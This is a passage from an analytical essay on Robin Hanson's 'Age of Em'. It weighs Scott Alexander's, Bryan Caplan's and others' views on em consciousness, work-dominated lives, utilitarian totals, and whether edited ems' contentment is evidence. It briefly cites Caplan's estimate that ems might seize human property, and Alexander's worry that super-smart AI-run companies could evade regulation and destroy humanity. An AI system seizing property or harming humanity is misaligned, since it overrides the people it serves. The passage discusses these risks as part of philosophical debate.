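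In *True Em Grit*, Hanson argues that ems would still have strong and often unpleasant feelings, such as pain, hunger and frustration, because these help a mind function. If so, removing them would make an em a worse worker. But this only shows that an em needs something to warn it of damage or push it to finish a task. A signal that did the same job without hurting would serve an employer equally well.

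The computing that a job requires might also produce experience automatically. A comment on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, apparently by Alexander himself, says that nobody knows what qualia (the felt qualities of experience) are or how much energy they use. It suggests that they could be a "zero-cost spandrel", a by-product that needs no extra resources. Employers would then save nothing by removing qualia, and doing so might damage the worker's abilities. This is a good reply to the assumption that competition must eliminate consciousness, and it counts against the fear that Alexander found in Bostrom.

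Bostrom's fear would come true if a process that used less computing could do the same work as consciousness. Like any other edit that reduced hardware costs, removing consciousness would let the edited ems undercut the rest. Researchers might not know that they had removed it. The edited em might stop talking about its feelings, but an employer who measured only output would have no reason to mind.

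The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that experts don't know whether AI systems are or will be conscious, and that society won't find out. He thinks the most advanced systems might be as richly conscious as ordinary humans within five to thirty years. If so, the program that replaces the battery company's chief executive might be conscious, and the Ascended Economy might not be empty. It wouldn't be empty if Hanson is right that nearly everything feels something. But Hanson allows that many of those feelings may be uninteresting, which is close to Alexander's complaint about edited ems.

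### "Morally neutral"

Near the end of the review, Alexander considers saying that Hanson's future is probably less horrible than the one we should expect, but decides he isn't sure. He says that one could, with "a certain amount of horror-suppressing", write off the Ascended Economy as morally neutral because its members would either have no conscious thought or be "stably wireheaded".

This leaves out a worker who is conscious but not permanently happy, the kind his own argument makes most likely. If employers tied reward to output, the worker would spend time wanting the reward as well as having it. If Hanson is right that frustration is useful, the worker might feel a great deal of it. Permanent pleasure isn't obviously neutral either. Judged by happiness alone, a world of trillions of blissful workers would be extremely good, so anyone who finds it horrifying must think that something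 besides pleasure matters.

An economy of workers with goals but no conscious experience might still include some whose interests count, though this is much more speculative than the claim that a suffering worker's interests count. In their introduction to a December 2025 interview with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Qureshi and Wiblin warn that we could be badly mistaken about what makes an AI matter morally. They say it isn't clear, for example, whether a rational agent needs conscious experience to justify its beliefs.

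Alexander's verdict also depends on what happens to biological humans. He thinks their investments might provide everything they need to live in "weird Amish-style enclaves" while the Ascended Economy carries on around them and leaves them alone. He judges this slightly worse than a future with superintelligent AI that shares human values, but much better than we have any right to expect.

Caplan gives a reason to doubt that the enclaves would last. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40% per human year, assuming about a hundred em generations in that year. At Hanson's typical speed of a thousand times human, with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty generations a year and the risk would be about 18%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and Caplan expects docile ems who would pose no serious threat. Hanson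 replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

Alexander is less hopeful in his follow-up post. He suggests that governments and charities could give every citizen shares in the Ascended Economy, which would be very good, at least temporarily. But companies smarter than their regulators would find loopholes in any rule that limited their profits, and they might destroy humanity if other companies could replace humans as investors. He thinks such a world "probably wouldn't be so bad for the first couple of years", and Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two.

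## Is a life given almost wholly to work worth living, and who should judge?

Nearly everyone in the em world is an em, so whether that world is good depends mostly on how ems' lives go. Hanson takes ems to be conscious and thinks most of their lives would be well worth living. He claims no special authority on this, and says in answers to Caplan that Econlib (2016) published that he presents himself in the book "as an expert on facts, not on values". But some of his reasons are factual, and research on working people is relevant to them.

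### Subsistence without squalor

Caplan's review on Econlib quotes the book's main passage on the subject. Poor ems would spend much of their time working, but they wouldn't have to endure hunger, dirt, illness, pain, exhausting physical labor or fear of sudden death. Automation would leave them jobs that are at least modestly challenging. They could have excellent entertainment in their free time, and could retire comfortably and indefinitely once they could no longer compete. Hanson also expects poverty to hurt less than it does now, because most ems would be poor and so poverty wouldn't signal low status.

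Hanson's own account makes this last claim doubtful. In his summary of the book's chapter on politics, he says that faster ems would have higher status and that clusters of speeds would form a class system. He expects each cluster to run about eight times as fast as the one below. An em could earn as much as its neighbours and still spend its life deferring to minds that think eight times faster.

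Hanson also tries to reassure readers by pointing out that living at subsistence is historically normal. Caplan says middle-class American parents would feel worse if they heard this about their own child's future. He is right that a condition isn't good just because it is common. Hanson's better argument is that subsistence used to mean hunger, disease and early death, and ems would earn subsistence wages without suffering these. That argument holds only if employers don't threaten ems with pain. Caplan expects that they would, while Hanson thinks it would rarely be profitable.

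The book's evaluation chapter, *Choices*, starts from the standards people use. In a survey about possible societies in 2050, people cared most about how honest, warm, caring and friendly the residents would be, and little about their wealth, pleasure or freedom. Hanson thinks ems would do well by this standard because he expects productive workers to be agreeable, conscientious and seldom neurotic. He also expects most ems to have a mental age over 50, which he associates with less lying and crime. But he suggests that people emphasize morality when they think about the far future because it makes a good impression. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what makes a future good. A world could also do well by this standard while its residents had hardly any freedom.

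Hanson also judges the em world by a utilitarian standard, the number of creatures who find their lives worth living. He says it does well by this standard too, because productive people are happier. Whether competition would preserve that happiness depends on why productive people are happier. If happiness makes people work better, employers have a reason to keep ems happy. If people are happy because success brings them money and admiration, ems who are all equally able and equally poor might not be happy, however productive they are. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom left open whether ems would be happy working all the time, partly for this reason.

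### Half the value, times a trillion

Before the book, Hanson roughly estimated the worth of such lives in *Are Workaholics Human?*, on Overcoming Bias. He uses "human" to mean something like "worthy of respect", and asks whether workaholics' lives are worth at least a tenth as much as typical ones. He answers that they are "usually no less than half as worth living, and often far more".

One reader took this as an insult to workaholics. Another replied, in the comments on Overcoming Bias, that Hanson values their lives at "at least half as much" as other people's, so half is a minimum. That is nearly right, but it omits the word "usually", which allows for some workaholic lives worth less than half. The figure is also based only on Hanson's impression of workaholics he has known, many of them engineers and none with an employer who could edit their minds.

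If there are enough ems, their lives can have more total value than human lives even if each is worth much less. Suppose that ten billion biological humans each have a life worth 1, and a trillion ems each have a life worth 0.5. The ems contribute 500 billion, fifty times the humans' 10 billion. If an em's life were worth only a tenth of a human's, the ems would still contribute ten times as much, and the totals would be equal only at a hundredth. Most ems are short-lived copies, so the trillion must be the number running at any moment. Speed widens the gap, because an em running at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand years while a human experiences one.

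This calculation assumes that welfare adds up across people, and that creating someone with a good life counts as much as giving an equal benefit to someone who already exists. Philosophers call this view total utilitarianism. Someone who judges by average welfare would reach the opposite verdict, because adding the ems in the example lowers the average from 1 to about 0.5, even though no human is worse off.

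The assumption also affects what people should do now. In his review of Hanson's book, McCluskey suspects Hanson of hinting that donors could do more good by increasing the number of happy ems than by helping today's poor. McCluskey doesn't think ems deserve charity for being poor, since most would be comfortable. But he says the argument for increasing their number deserves more respect and a more detailed analysis.

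Large numbers magnify mistakes as well. If an em's life were slightly bad, worth -0.1, a trillion of them would subtract 100 billion, ten times the value of all the human lives in the example. Philosophers don't even agree that ordinary human lives are good on balance. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts Derek Parfit, who leaned towards thinking that the good in history will outweigh the bad, with David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people. So Hanson has to show that em lives are clearly worth more than zero before their number counts in his favour.

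He also hopes for more than that, and his post concludes that the em revolution looks "more glorious than horrifying". A reader objected that lives merely worth living would make it "moderately good" at best. A total utilitarian could reply that a trillion moderately good lives add up to something glorious. The reader's description seems more accurate to anyone who doubts that welfare adds up this way.

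### Is Alexander just a forager?

Hanson explains Alexander's distaste for the em world with a theory of history. He thinks foragers valued leisure, sharing, travel and variety, and that it took strong social pressure to turn them into farmers, who valued work, order, hierarchy and religion. As people have grown rich, that pressure has weakened, and industrial societies have drifted back towards forager values. Except about sex, ems would tend to think more like farmers, because they would be poor again.

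In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson places Alexander on the forager side. He says that Alexander dislikes civilization's move away from the forager way of life and doesn't think larger populations, greater comfort and longer lives make up for it. In Hanson's view, Alexander prizes leisure so highly that he sees no moral value in people focused on their work. Hanson finds this ironic, because Alexander's job and essays seem to leave him little time for leisure. He adds that most of the people we respect and celebrate tend to be workaholics, so he can't believe that most of us would find no value in ems who work as hard.

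Caplan doubts the scale. He says income has almost no correlation with conservatism, because rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. If he is right, poverty alone might not give ems the whole set of farmer values. Even if the theory is correct, it explains only where a preference for leisure comes from. It could also explain Hanson's respect for hard work as a farmer value, and neither explanation would show which attitude is right.

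The charge is partly fair, because on Alexander's spectrum ems without leisure are already closer to an economy without people, even before anyone edits their minds. But in *Book Review* he is mostly horrified by workers who "never have nor want to have any thought" about anything except the task in front of them. Alexander's own life shows how different that is from working long hours, since he writes essays about whatever interests him and could stop. If a hospital could keep him from thinking about anything but his patients, he might be a more attentive psychiatrist, but he wouldn't write the essays. Hanson's example is a good reply to the claim that hard work makes a life worthless, but Alexander doesn't make that claim.

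Admiration is also weak evidence that a life is good for the person living it. People admire a soldier who dies saving others without thinking the soldier was lucky. They celebrate hard-working scientists and founders largely for what they achieve, and most of those people chose their own goals.

A stricter defender of leisure would object even if the workers were willing. Aeon's *If work dominated your every moment would life be worth living?* discusses "total work", the German philosopher Josef Pieper's term in *Leisure: The Basis of Culture* (1948) for the process that turns human beings into workers and nothing else. Pieper thought that resting in order to work better was still part of work, so the breaks that Hanson defends for their effect on productivity wouldn't count as leisure. On this view, most em lives would lack something essential however much the ems enjoyed them, and Hanson's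 charge fits Pieper better than it fits Alexander.

### Enthusiasts and addicts

Whether heavy workers have good lives seems to depend a great deal on why they work. The psychologist Adrian Furnham, writing in Fortune (2015), distinguishes enthusiasts, who work because they want to, from addicts, who work because they feel they have to. Taris and de Jonge (2023), in *Workaholism*, trace this distinction through fifty years of research. In 1992 the psychologists Spence and Robbins measured how involved people were in their work, how driven they felt by inner pressure, and how much they enjoyed it. Among very involved workers, some felt driven and got little enjoyment, some enjoyed their work without feeling especially driven, and some felt driven and also enjoyed it.

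Most researchers now use "workaholism" only for compulsive work, and call a positive, fulfilling absorption in one's job "work engagement". Compulsive workers report more burnout, anxiety and trouble sleeping, lower satisfaction with life and more conflict between work and home. A 2016 meta-analysis found no significant link between workaholism and overall performance, and later studies found either no link or a negative one. Engaged workers also work long hours, but they are generally happier and healthier, and they perform better than others.

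Most of these studies survey people only once, so they can't show that compulsion causes the harm. Some of the harm is also part of the definition, so a person who works constantly and thrives is unlikely to count as a workaholic. Hanson uses "workaholic" in its everyday sense, for anyone who works very hard, so the poor health of compulsive workers doesn't refute him.

The research supports him in one respect. If engaged workers perform best, a firm that copies its best workers will mostly copy people who like their jobs. Furnham thinks happy workaholics are rather rare, but that hardly matters when copies of a thousand people can staff an entire economy. Minds without bodies would also avoid some of the physical harm.

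But choosing the right people may not be enough. Taris and de Jonge find that personality is only weakly related to workaholism, while heavy demands and a competitive culture of overwork matter more. An em economy would probably have both, and someone who loved the work as a human might feel trapped by it after a century as an em. A firm could avoid this by restoring a copy saved while the worker was still enthusiastic. Taris and de Jonge also associate engagement with control over the job and opportunities to learn. These would be harder to provide, since a copy that exists for an hour to finish one assigned task has little of either.

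Many ems might love their work and feel unable to stop, because they would run out of money for hardware if they did. Thrive Global's *What if I told you that being a workaholic isn't always bad?* quotes the management researcher Nancy Rothbard, who says that people with workaholic tendencies who love their jobs are "buffered" from the health risks. That is encouraging for Hanson, but it concerns people whose love of their work is their own, and studies of human workers can't show how life would go for someone whose employer controls their enthusiasm.

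### Seeing the era as its residents would

Hanson asks readers to look at the em world from the point of view of its typical residents before judging it, to see what they enjoy and take pride in, and to hear what they would criticize about our era. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reproduces, he compares readers to parents who are thinking of disowning a child, such as a son who refuses to fight for his country or takes a job with a cigarette company. Hanson advises the parents to study the child's life first, and to ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of their core values or only an opinion they picked up. He notes that foragers often despised farmers, and farmers often despised industrial life. If a reader looks carefully and still wants to disown the ems, Hanson writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

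Alexander accepts much of this. He agrees that our traditionalist ancestors would have been as horrified by us as some of us are by ems. He also concedes that it is hard to argue on utilitarian grounds with a world where everyone is really happy working eighteen hours a day because employers selected people who feel that way. The eighteen-hour figure is Alexander's; Hanson guessed about twelve.

Alexander can't stand the common argument that, since people's ancestors were wrong to oppose racial equality and secularism, whatever values come next will probably be an improvement too. He thinks people can say this only because they imagine future values slightly more progressive than their own. He once read a science fiction story set in an ordinary spacefaring future, except that rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even speculating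 about it. Alexander concludes that nobody has really accepted value drift until they have considered values they find repugnant. He credits Hanson with describing a future that will upset even people who say such changes don't worry them, but isn't sure Hanson deserves credit for not being upset himself.

He then points out that Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World* also has little crime, plenty of food and full employment. Dystopian fiction exists, he says, to remind us that we value more than material security. A Future of Life Institute review of Hanson's book draws nearly the opposite lesson from the novel: mass consumerism, drugs for happiness and a freer attitude to sex have since become commonplace, yet most people today would still choose their own way of life over that of the 1930s. That is a fair warning against trusting a first reaction. But Huxley's society also conditions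 people from infancy to love the jobs it assigns them. This is the part of the novel closest to Alexander's fear, and it hasn't come true, nor would many people today welcome it.

Caplan questions how far values have drifted. He finds Shakespeare's characters more believable than those in modern fiction, and Roman historians easier to follow than modern ones, and concludes that human nature is largely constant. If he is right, earlier generations changed their customs but had much the same minds. Past changes in values would then be a poor guide to what ems would be like, because em employers could choose which minds to copy and then alter them.

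In his last defence, Alexander asks whether he may admit that his values are "provincial and arbitrary" and still fight for them. This defence has some merit, because people can only decide what future to work for by the values they have, and learning that those values have a history doesn't give them better ones. But an em could defend working all day in the same way. The defence can therefore justify Alexander's opposition to the em world, but it gives no reason to think that ems would be mistaken about their own lives.

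In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz recounts an exchange about AI that raises the same problem. Robin, apparently Hanson, asks how anyone can say that an AI has the wrong values without knowing what their own values fundamentally are. Katja replies that even if she isn't sure what she does care about, she wouldn't like a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She is surely right that people can recognize a bad outcome without a complete theory of good ones. But her example involves no experience, and it is much less obvious how to judge the lives of a trillion ems who report that they are happy.

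### Is an em's contentment evidence?

Hanson's best answer is that every contented mind became content through a process it didn't choose. Evolution, parents and schools shaped what humans enjoy. Nobody tells a naturally cheerful person that their happiness is unreliable because they inherited it. If selection for liking work discredits what ems say about their lives, then selection for survival and reproduction should also discredit what humans say about theirs. An em copied from a workaholic also has a better claim than most people to have chosen its life, because the original person knew what hard work was like and kept doing it.

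Employers would select for willingness to work, which isn't quite the same as happiness. Suppose a firm interviews a hundred people and thirty say they love their work, but ten of those thirty are deceiving themselves. If the firm copies all thirty equally, millions of ems will say they love their work, and a third of them will be wrong. Asking more ems won't reveal this, because they all give the same answer.

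Such self-deception may be common. Magnus Vinding's *Narrative Self-Deception* discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's speculative hypothesis that minds tell themselves a hopeful story about their lives because it keeps them going. A person might then judge life "pretty good" overall while finding few of its moments worth repeating. If so, this undermines human testimony too, and Hanson can fairly say that ems are no worse off. But an em that judged its life bad would get no more copies, so ems would face much stronger pressure towards a hopeful story.

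Editing creates a greater problem than selection. A worker whom the firm only selected can still become miserable if the job does, so the worker's contentment is some evidence about the conditions. If an employer sets the contentment directly, the worker will feel it under any conditions, and it is no longer evidence about them. The economist Amartya Sen made a milder version of this point about human beings. People who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want only what they can get, so a measure of their satisfaction can hide how badly others treat them. An edited em would be an extreme case, since the employer who benefits from its low expectations would also have created them.

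If a daughter joined a cigarette company after thinking it over, the parents in Hanson's comparison should listen to her reasons. But her enthusiasm would only alarm them if they learned that the company had drugged her until she could think of nothing but work.

A hedonist, who believes that pleasure is all that makes a life good, can still defend the edited em, because the em's contentment matters in itself and doesn't need to be evidence of anything. Alexander therefore finds it hard to fault the happy workers on utilitarian grounds, so his objection has to rest on valuing something else, such as the freedom to think about more than one's job.

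Ems would at least have a better way to check than humans do. Hanson expects that they could afford to save a copy of themselves every few minutes. Someone could run a copy saved before the edit, show it the life its successor leads, and ask whether it would accept that life. The saved copy would know the worker's tastes firsthand, and the edit would not have shaped its opinion. It might still be prejudiced against an unfamiliar way of living, as Hanson thinks we are. An employer could also run the test on many people and hire only those whose saved copies approved, so the answer would be most informative if someone other than the employer chose whom to ask.
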